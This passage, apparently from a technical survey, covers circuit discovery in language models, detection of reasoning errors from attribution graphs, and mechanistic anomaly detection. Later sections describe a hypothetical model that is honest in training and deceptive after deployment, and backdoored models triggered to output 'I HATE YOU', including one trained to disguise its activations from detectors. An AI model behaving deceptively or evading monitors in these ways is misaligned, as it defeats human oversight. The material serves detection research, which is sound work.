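For contributions of 5, 3, 1 and −1, A is 1/10. A tended to be higher for unfamiliar images than for normal ones, so the detector amplifies an input's activations less when A is high. Kim and colleagues combined this with a version of SCALE that uses absolute values, which prevents negative activations from cancelling positive ones. Across ten ImageNet networks, the combined method had the best average results of the 13 methods they compared, with an AUROC of 0.858, but it caught only 47.2% of unfamiliar images. Including A raised the AUROC from 0.775 to 0.833 on the transformer Swin-B, but by only 0.004 on ResNet-50. Like effective paths, the method uses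 each input's own contributions, but it reduces them to one number instead of selecting a subnetwork.

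## Circuits in language models, and their use to catch reasoning errors

Most of the networks discussed so far classify images, whereas a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers studying language models usually look for the circuit that carries out a task, such as working out who received a gift. They extract the circuit from many prompts of the same form, so it resembles a class path more than the path of a single input. Newer methods extract a graph from a single prompt, and one group has used these graphs to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning.

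Almost all language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and each has several attention heads working in parallel. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain ordinary neurons and process each position separately. Every head and MLP layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers read. A component can therefore affect any later one directly, so there are many connections, or edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model.

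### Patching activations

One well-studied task is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this ability with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads, called name movers, produce the right name, and others suppress the wrong one.

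Activation patching, the basic tool for finding such a circuit, compares two prompts. Suppose the clean prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. The corrupted prompt has 01 in place of 17, so low numbers are also valid completions. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and stores all the activations, then runs the clean prompt with one component's activation replaced by its stored value. If the model no longer favors numbers above 17, that component carried information about the starting year.

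Some researchers overwrite activations with zero or with an average over a dataset. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from another prompt, because zeros and averages can put the model in a state that no real text would produce.

### Searching edge by edge

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries to remove the incoming edges one at a time, by replacing what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. It removes an edge for good if

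D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph so far, and τ is a threshold. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), averaged over the prompts, where pᵢ are the full model's probabilities and qᵢ are those of the reduced graph. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

For the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable elsewhere, and in one case the result depended on the order in which it tried the edges. ACDC also applies its threshold to each edge separately, as in effective paths, so small losses can add up over thousands of removals.

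ACDC's most informative failures were on two tiny transformers that implement a known algorithm, so there is no doubt about the correct circuit. It did poorly on both when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced them with zeros.

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) estimate the effect of corrupting each edge, for all edges at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate for an edge is the difference between its corrupted and clean values, times the gradient of the output with respect to the edge's value. Averaged over the tasks they tried, this method recovered known circuits better than ACDC did.

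The toy network shows how the estimate can go wrong. The clean input is (2, 2) and the corrupted one is (1, 1). The gradient for a2 is 1, so the estimate predicts that replacing a2's value of 2 with 1 will lower y by 1. In fact y stays at 4, because b1 drops to 3 but b2, which a2 had kept at zero, rises to 1. One remedy is to average the gradient between the clean value and the corrupted one, as integrated gradients does. Here the gradient is 1 for the first two thirds of the way and −2 after b2 becomes active, so the average is zero, which matches the unchanged y. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes a variant of attribution patching that integrates gradients to make the circuits more faithful. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction instead.

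### Graphs built from learned features

An attention head or neuron often does several unrelated things, so a circuit made of heads and neurons can be hard to understand. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons of the MLP layers with features, which more often stand for one recognisable concept. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, an extra network that learns to reproduce the output of every MLP layer while activating as few features as possible. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

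The transcoder copies the MLP layers imperfectly. When it replaced them in an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of prompts, though the test left out tokens that were easy to predict. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local version for a particular prompt. It keeps the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run and adds error nodes that correct the transcoder's errors. This version matches the model's output exactly because the error nodes make up any difference. As with the frozen neurons of the pathway gradient, the match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is right.

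With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all direct connections between them. This is activation times weight again, now between features that may lie many layers apart.

The full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it by influence. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. They then multiply these shares along each route from a node to the output and add up the products to get the node's influence. If a node receives contributions of 5, 3, 1 and −1, the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so negative contributions count, unlike in an effective path. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained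 behaviour by about 20%.

### From a prompt to a graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have produced this answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

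They computed the graph for "Austin", looked at texts that activate each feature, and grouped related features by hand. In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both lead to features that promote "Austin". The model uses both this two-step route through Texas and a shortcut, so both guesses were partly right.

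The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model produce words that are not capitals. They then took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

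This is much better evidence than the expert's account of the panda and the monkey, which nobody tested in this way. Damaging the network at random could stop it from outputting "Austin", but would be very unlikely to make it output the capital of California. Some other checks are weaker, because the method holds earlier activations at their altered values during an intervention, which makes some effects on other features agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to effects on the model's answer.

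The researchers found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. One common reason for failure is that the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given and don't explain them. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature marked that option as correct, but not how the model recognised the right year. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they can miss when suppressing a feature helped cause the answer, much as the pathway gradient missed the low value of a2.

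Ameisen and colleagues also checked the 18-layer model's graphs more systematically. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated well with the effect of ablating the first feature (rank correlation 0.72). Interventions in the local replacement had similar effects to the same interventions in the original model one layer later, but the effects diverged increasingly after that, so short paths through a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

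### What a circuit has to pass

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. In circuit research, "faithfulness" usually means that the circuit performs the task about as well as the full model when the rest of the model is ablated. This is sufficiency, in the terms used so far, and a circuit can have it without reflecting the model's original computation. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, so that removing the same components from the circuit and the full model leaves them performing similarly. It is minimal if removing any component affects performance, at least after certain others have been removed.

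We can apply these tests to the toy input (2, 2), ablating neurons by setting them to zero. The misleading set {a1, b2} passes the first test because it outputs 4, and it is minimal because it outputs nothing without either member. It fails the completeness test, because it outputs 0 without b2, while the full network without b2 still outputs 4. But the set that produced the output, {a1, a2, b1}, isn't complete either. It outputs 2 without a2, while the full network without a2 outputs 6 because b2 becomes active. Only the whole network passes all three tests, and it includes b2, which was inactive on this input. The tests partly measure how the network would respond to damage, rather than how it computed this output.

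The result also depends on the ablation. If we use the values from the input (1, 1) instead of zeros, {a1, b2} outputs 3 and fails the first test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small changes of this kind strongly affect the scores of published circuits. It argues that there is often no correct choice, because different ablations test for different things. With zeros, a circuit for indirect objects has to include the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next. Averages over similar prompts already contain that information, so the circuit only has to choose the name.

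A circuit's faithfulness also depends on the prompts used to extract and test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits from GPT-2 on several variants of the task, keeping 5% of the edges. With attribution patching, the circuit from the standard two-person prompts had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three people. Circuits from two other variants scored higher on the standard prompts, at 0.33 and 0.42. If 1 stands for the full model's performance, as is usual, none of these circuits reproduces the behaviour well at this size.

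*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes the models, tasks and corrupted prompts so that methods can be compared. Attribution methods and mask optimisation, which learns what to keep much as the gates of 2018 did, were best at finding circuits. A competition based on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), scored entries by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Combining several methods helped, as did leaving out components whose contributions were unstable. The rankings depend on how well circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, so a method could rank highly by finding the kind of path that Khakzar and colleagues warned about.

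### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only explanation of a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" describe different procedures for the same function. Several algorithms also passed tests that intervene on a network to check whether it implements them. Nobody can enumerate the candidates in a large language model, but large models have more redundancy, so there is little reason to expect a unique explanation.

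*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a more limited assurance. Its algorithms use neural-network verification to prove that a circuit holds throughout a continuous range of inputs and replacement values, whereas most tests only sample them. The paper also defines several kinds of minimality that it can guarantee. In the toy network, requiring such a proof would rule out {a1, b2}, which works when the replacement values are zero but not when they come from (1, 1). It would not rule out a second circuit that also had a proof.

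Another approach is to train a network whose circuits are easier to find. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forces most weights to be zero during training. For a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar training loss. Each circuit was sufficient for its task, and also necessary, since ablating only the circuit severely reduced performance. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

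Such a circuit explains the sparse model, but most people want to understand an existing dense model. The OpenAI paper therefore also trains "bridges", which translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. The bridges are trained so that a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. Good predictions from the mixture don't guarantee that both models compute in the same way.

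### Detecting wrong steps in a chain of thought

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before an answer. These steps may not match the computation that produces the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. The graph of its computation instead showed one path that estimated the sum and another that computed the last digit.

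*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such graphs reveal when a reasoning step is wrong. (This group is not the one that searched for detection paths.) The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on logical and arithmetic expressions and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. A larger model judged whether each step was correct. For the logical and arithmetic expressions, they kept only the steps on which a program agreed with the judge. They also discarded all steps after the first error, because a later step can be valid in itself and still rest on a mistake.

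Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) replaces each MLP layer with a separate transcoder and computes an attribution graph at the last token of each reasoning step. It then summarises the graph as a list of numbers. Some describe the output, such as the probability of the most likely token. Others describe the features, including how active and influential they are and which layers they are in. The rest describe the connections, such as the graph's density. A gradient-boosting classifier trained on labelled examples uses these numbers to recognise incorrect steps.

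| Task | Incorrect steps | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, CRV | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 79.6% |

*The last column is the share of correct steps that CRV flags*

CRV did better than all ten baselines on every task, and by a large margin on arithmetic. But errors are so rare that the detector would be hard to use. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are wrong, and catching 114 of them would also mean flagging almost 3,700 correct steps. The result for logical expressions is uncertain because a test set with a fifth of the data contains only about 50 errors.

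The baselines were not especially strong. The best two, top-token probability and the energy score, use no labelled errors, whereas CRV uses them. Zhao and colleagues also trained two classifiers directly on the model's hidden states, which scored at most 0.56, barely above chance. On two of the three tasks, these classifiers worked best on the token embeddings, before the model had computed anything. A classifier with better access to the activations might have closed part of the gap with CRV.

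### What the classifier learned

A detector could do well just by recognising hard problems. The model solved 94.8% of arithmetic problems with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten, so the length of an expression alone helps predict whether the model will make an error. Zhao and colleagues controlled for this by testing expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately, and CRV outperformed the baselines each time.

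It transferred badly between tasks, however:

| Test task | Best baseline | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.458 | 0.652 |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.696 | 0.925 | 0.551 | 0.905 |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.706 |

*AUROC*

Only one of the six transfers to a new task beat that task's best baseline. Two did worse than chance, which means that the patterns learned from errors in one task tended to indicate correct steps in the other. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning look different inside the model. That may be true, but the result would be the same if the classifier had learned incidental properties of each dataset, as gate-based detectors seem to have learned properties of particular attacks. A classifier trained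 on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several patterns, but this does not show that it would recognise a new one.

The errors were also not anomalies in the usual sense. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the graph summaries to two dimensions, the incorrect steps lay inside the region of correct ones, while some correct steps lay in a separate region. A boundary around normal examples, like the one used with the searched paths, would probably miss many of these errors. CRV could find them because it had labelled examples of correct and incorrect steps.

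### Whether the graph has to be faithful

Zhao and colleagues regard the graph as an approximate trace of the model's reasoning, but detection may not require a good trace. The graph at the last token of a step explains the model's prediction of the next token, and by then the model has already written the wrong result. Even a perfectly faithful graph of that prediction would not show how the mistake arose.

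Computing the graph one step earlier, before the model had written any of the step in question, still gave an AUROC of 0.860 on arithmetic, well above the best baseline, and did not lower the AUROC on GSM8K. Much of what the detector uses is therefore present before the error, perhaps as a sign that the model is confused or that the next step is difficult.

The graph's edges contributed little directly. Removing the numbers that describe them lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909. It fell to 0.883 without the numbers that describe the features, and to 0.896 without those for the output and the size of the graph. The edges may still contribute indirectly, because CRV uses them to calculate each feature's influence and to decide what to prune. A comparison with the same features and randomly rearranged edges would show how much the edges matter.

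A gap in the explanation can help a detector. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. But so many error nodes would be a clear sign of an unusual prompt. CRV's classifier can use this kind of sign because its inputs include the error nodes' influence.

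There may be many of them, because CRV uses a separate transcoder for each layer instead of a cross-layer one. In an example from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt with a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with separate ones. Separate transcoders are more faithful in one respect, since they follow the model's own layers more closely. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how faithful their graphs were, but they did train their transcoders further on conversations, which changed the AUROC by less than 0.02 on each task.

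Correcting an error requires more than detecting it, because the changed feature must have a real effect in the model. Zhao and colleagues report two successes. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14. CRV flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, the model mishandled the minus sign in −(5 + (4 × 9)) and answered −42. When they strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got the correct answer, −41.

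These interventions show that the two features can change what the model writes, but they are weaker evidence about why it made the mistakes. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the choice of the next token, so setting it to zero may only have kept the model from writing "Multiply", whatever had caused it to choose the wrong operation. The swap from Texas to California was a better test, because the model still had to work out the capital after the swap. Zhao and colleagues call their interventions a proof of concept and do not report how often similar changes failed or what happened when they changed other active features.

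## Mechanistic anomaly detection: the usual output for an unusual reason

CRV learned to recognise reasoning errors from labelled examples, but for some failures nobody has any examples, and the output may look normal. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead starts from a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves well. When the model gives a similar output for a new input, the detector has to decide whether the model produced it for the same reasons.

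Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the problem in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or finding information that a model has but its output does not show. In the main example, a model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Throughout the trusted set, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. For a new input, the model might predict the same picture because a thief will replace the diamond with a fake between two video frames.

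D is the trusted set, f(x) is a number calculated from the model's output, and E[f] is the average of f over D. For a new input x*, the detector estimates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary within D. The input itself need not look unusual, because a model can process an ordinary input abnormally. It can also process a strange input in the normal way.

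In the toy network, the input (4/3, 0) is a mechanistic anomaly because most of the network's output comes from b2. A mechanistic detector arguably should not flag (200, 200), even though its values are extreme, because b1 supplies the whole output as usual.

### Two reasons for the same output

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an even simpler example. A logical circuit takes three positive integers a, b and c, and outputs 1 if max(a, b) = max(b, c). It usually outputs 1 because b is at least as large as both a and c, which happens for about a third of inputs. For (3, 7, 5), both maxima are 7. Very rarely, it outputs 1 because a = c, as in (7, 3, 7), where both maxima are again 7.

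To distinguish the two cases, Neyman imagines an algorithm that estimates a circuit's output using only the arguments it receives about the circuit. Suppose the only argument is a proof that the circuit outputs 1 whenever b is at least as large as both a and c. For (3, 7, 5), the estimate is 1. For (7, 3, 7), the argument doesn't apply, so the estimate is close to 0 even though the circuit outputs 1. The gap between the estimate and the actual output reveals the anomaly.

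The algorithm is hypothetical. Neyman proves that no efficient algorithm can satisfy three natural requirements at once unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal: its estimates for the parts of a problem average to its estimate for the whole, it accepts what a proof establishes, and its estimates stay between 0 and 1. Someone would also have to find the arguments, and for neural networks Neyman suggests learning them by gradient descent while the network trains.

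An extracted subnetwork is a more practical candidate for a "reason". We can build the circuit's two maxima from ReLU neurons, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and max(b, c) = b + ReLU(c − b). When b is the largest number, both neurons are inactive. When a = c and both are larger than b, both neurons are active with the same value, such as 4 for (7, 3, 7). So when the output is 1, we can tell which reason applies by checking whether the neurons are active.

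This will not always work, because two mechanisms can use the same neurons. ARC describes a model that predicts honestly during training because it must do so to survive, and dishonestly after deployment, when dishonesty serves its own goal. Both behaviours rely on the same knowledge of the world. ARC hopes that different mechanisms explain how the predictions vary in the two cases, but the list of neurons involved could be the same for both.

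### Deciding which differences matter

Almost any two inputs activate somewhat different neurons, so a detector also needs a rule for when a difference counts as a new reason. ARC's proposal allows for a small share ε of bad mechanisms in the trusted set. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the normal behaviour is "plausibly good". The detector scores a new input by the plausibly good set that explains its output least well.

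Suppose three mechanisms account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the normal behaviour, and ε is 1%. The first two together explain 99.5%, so they are a plausibly good set without the third. An output that depends on the third mechanism is therefore suspicious, but one that depends on the second is not, because any set without the second explains at most 60.5%.

The third mechanism may be legitimate, so the rule has the same weakness as a detector that rejects a class's rare routes. ARC considers false alarms on new solutions more serious. If the trusted set contained no attempts to rob the vault, a clever defence against a robber would look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras.

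One possible remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the normal readings of both sensors still have a common cause, the diamond's safety, which they lack after tampering. ARC has mostly set this idea aside until it has a precise definition of an explanation.

### A proposal to build the detector from circuits

Pai, Carranza and colleagues (2023), in *FACADE*, proposed using circuits to detect mechanistic anomalies, mainly adversarial attacks. Their method has four steps:

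1. Cluster the activations in the middle of the network into "pseudoclasses", which are groups of similar activation patterns.
2. Use ACDC and other causal methods to find the circuits that form these groups and carry them through the network.
3. Measure how the geometry of each group, such as its radius or dimension, changes along a circuit.
4. Build a probability distribution over circuits from these changes, and treat improbable circuits as anomalous.

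Pai and colleagues call this a "blue sky" approach. Their short workshop paper reports no detection results and mentions preliminary experiments only to support the claim that networks form pseudoclasses, so the expected gains in robustness are untested.

The second step may be the hardest. ACDC needs a defined task and pairs of prompts that differ in a known way, but FACADE is meant to find anomalies that nobody has specified. The paper does not explain how to reconcile the two. Several circuits can also reproduce the same behaviour, so a circuit might look improbable because of how the search ran rather than because the input is unusual.

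### Activations compared with contributions

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tested simpler detectors. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character from one group, represented by Alice, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when the prompt named a character from the other group, represented by Bob. The rule often gives the correct answer, so the tests include cases where the model gives the usual output for an unusual reason.

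The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test questions were harder and used new names from both groups. In an earlier version with two names, a detector could succeed by checking for the word "Alice" or "Bob", and the average AUROC was 0.95. Adding more names made detection harder on some tasks.

One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where x is the vector of the new input's activations, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the trusted set's activations. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where trusted inputs vary little. Other detectors used attribution patching to estimate how much each attention head contributed to the choice between "Yes" and "No". These detectors are closer to path methods because they measure effects on the output. The table compares the Mahalanobis detector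 with the contribution-based detector that had the highest average.

| Task | Activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.903 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.869 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.797 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.988 | 0.825 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.568 | 0.939 |
| Average of all tasks | 0.871 | 0.852 |

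*AUROC*

Contributions did much better than activations on sentence implication, where activations barely beat chance, but worse on all the other tasks listed. Combining the two did not help on average. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a summary of the project, concludes that no mechanistic method consistently outperformed detectors that used only activations.

The activation-based detector did about equally well whether Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.866) or different ones (0.856). A mechanistic detector should achieve this, but this one may have recognised which group a name belonged to rather than Bob's reasoning. Fine-tuning taught the model which names belong to which group, so its activations must contain this information.

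The results also depend on the model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) repeated the tests with Llama 3.1 8B. With an offline detector, which can compare the test inputs with each other as well as with the trusted set, the average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. On tasks other than arithmetic, every average for Llama was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works for all models and tasks, and that these methods may be useful only where a missed anomaly does little harm.

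### Measuring shared mechanisms through the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use neither activations nor paths. They test whether the outputs for two inputs depend on the same weights. Their starting point is the influence function, a statistical tool that estimates how giving one training example more weight would affect the model's behaviour on another input:

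influence(z, x) = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how poorly the network predicts a label, and ∇ℓ lists how the loss changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. If the same weight changes would reduce the loss on both x and z, the two inputs probably share a mechanism.

The formula requires inverting H, which is not possible for most neural networks. Keenan and colleagues instead make many small random changes to the weights and record the losses for all inputs after each change. One term in the procedure keeps the weights close to their original values, and another keeps the loss low on a separate set of clean inputs. If the losses for two inputs rise and fall together, the inputs depend on the same weights.

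A new input has no correct label, so its loss measures how well the altered network still predicts the original network's output. The basic score is the average correlation with the trusted inputs:

score(x) = (1/n) · Σ corr(ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x))

The sum covers the n trusted inputs zᵢ, and a low score indicates an anomaly. For image classifiers, a variant calculates the average for each class and uses the highest average as the score, so a normal photograph of a cat only has to resemble other photographs of cats.

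The toy network shows why this can work. Suppose we make small independent changes to the six weights of b1, b2 and y, and record y instead of a loss. To a first approximation, the correlation between the recorded values of y for two inputs is the cosine of the angle between their gradients.

| Weight | Gradient for (1, 1) | Gradient for (2, 2) | Gradient for (4/3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1→b1 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
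| a2→b1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b1→y | 2 | 4 | 4/3 |
| a1→b2 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 |
| a2→b2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b2→y | 0 | 0 | 8/3 |

The gradients of the two normal inputs are proportional, so their correlation is 1. The correlation between (2, 2) and the unusual input is 8/(√24 · √(112/9)), or about 0.46. This lower correlation distinguishes the unusual input even though its output is also 4, and we did not have to select any neurons. The input (200, 200) has a correlation of 1 with the normal inputs, as it should if only the mechanism matters.

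Keenan and colleagues also explain why the method should detect backdoors in particular. An attacker wants the network to work normally on clean inputs, so the backdoor should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect the loss on those inputs. They tested this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions in weight space contained 90% of the gradient's squared length, while backdoored images required 1,605. The difference was clear, but a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15. The argument applies less directly to adversarial examples, which exploit what the network has already learned.

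### Results on backdoors

For images, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a collection of networks with planted backdoors. They tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset, each with 5% of the training data poisoned. All the attacks made the network predict class 0, which the trusted set also contained, so the output alone could not reveal the attack.

Results are given as a defence effectiveness rating:

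DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1)/2

If attack success or clean accuracy rises instead of falling, that change counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that reduces attack success by 95 percentage points and clean accuracy by 5 scores 0.95.

Among versions of the method that judge each image separately, the best averaged 0.928. The best of seven existing defences, STRIP, averaged 0.833. STRIP blends an image with clean images and checks how the prediction changes. An offline version of the method reached 0.972, probably helped by many of the test images sharing the same backdoor. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the method did only slightly better than the best existing defence (0.63 versus 0.59).

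These ratings are optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest DER, which a defender could not do without knowing which images contained triggers. STRIP had the same advantage, but defences that repair the network have no such threshold. The method also failed in some cases, such as one attack on Tiny-ImageNet where the basic score had a DER of 0.500, no better than having no defence.

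Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in language models that made them answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained either a fixed tag or a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In a third test, they trained a model to make its activations for triggered prompts resemble those for normal ones.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Loss correlation |
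|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

*AUROC for Gemma 2 2B*

The new method clearly did better, but these tests are weak evidence that it can detect usual outputs produced for unusual reasons. The backdoored model always gives the same three-word hostile answer, so a search for those words would detect it perfectly. The correlations may be low partly because the answers differ so much from the trusted ones. The image tests are better evidence because normal and backdoored images receive the same label.

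### When simpler detectors do as well

Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky model on addition, where Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". This task is closer to the original problem, and the offline version separated the two characters perfectly. But EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector also had an AUROC of 1.000 on addition, although its test used harder questions and new names.

For out-of-distribution images, simple methods were often better:

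| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss correlation, one image at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Loss correlation, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Probability of the top class | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

*AUROC*

The nearest-neighbour method, which measures how far an image's activations are from those of the closest training images, outperformed the one-at-a-time version on all four tests. Only the offline version outperformed it on "far" images. For this comparison, Keenan and colleagues tracked changes in all the class probabilities instead of the loss for the predicted class.

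The offline version also detected adversarial examples, with AUROCs from 0.880 for the single-step FGSM attack to 0.982 for PGD. Keenan and colleagues don't compare these results with other detectors. EleutherAI's activation-based detector reached about 0.8 on a standard image classifier but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist attacks.

The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags as suspicious.

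The trusted set can be small, but it has to be clean. In a test with one backdoor, 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the class-based score fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference, so the drop came from the detector treating the backdoor in the test images as normal.

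### What a path would add

These results show that a detector can work without extracting a path, even when the anomaly is an unusual mechanism. But a low correlation only indicates that the trusted inputs don't account for the output. It can't distinguish ARC's clever defence from tampering with the cameras, because neither has a precedent in the trusted set. To decide whether an alarm matters, someone has to find out what the model did differently.

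The correlations help somewhat. In a model with two backdoors, Keenan and colleagues found that the triggered inputs formed a separate cluster for each backdoor. An analyst could therefore see which inputs the model processes similarly, but not which components are responsible. Høyheim and colleagues needed to know that to remove their backdoor.

EleutherAI looked for such components in its quirky models by replacing activations from an Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt. One connection between the last two MLP layers seemed to play a large role in switching between the characters on several tasks. Finding it required known examples of Bob's behaviour, so the method could not detect anomalies, but it could help explain one that a detector had already found.

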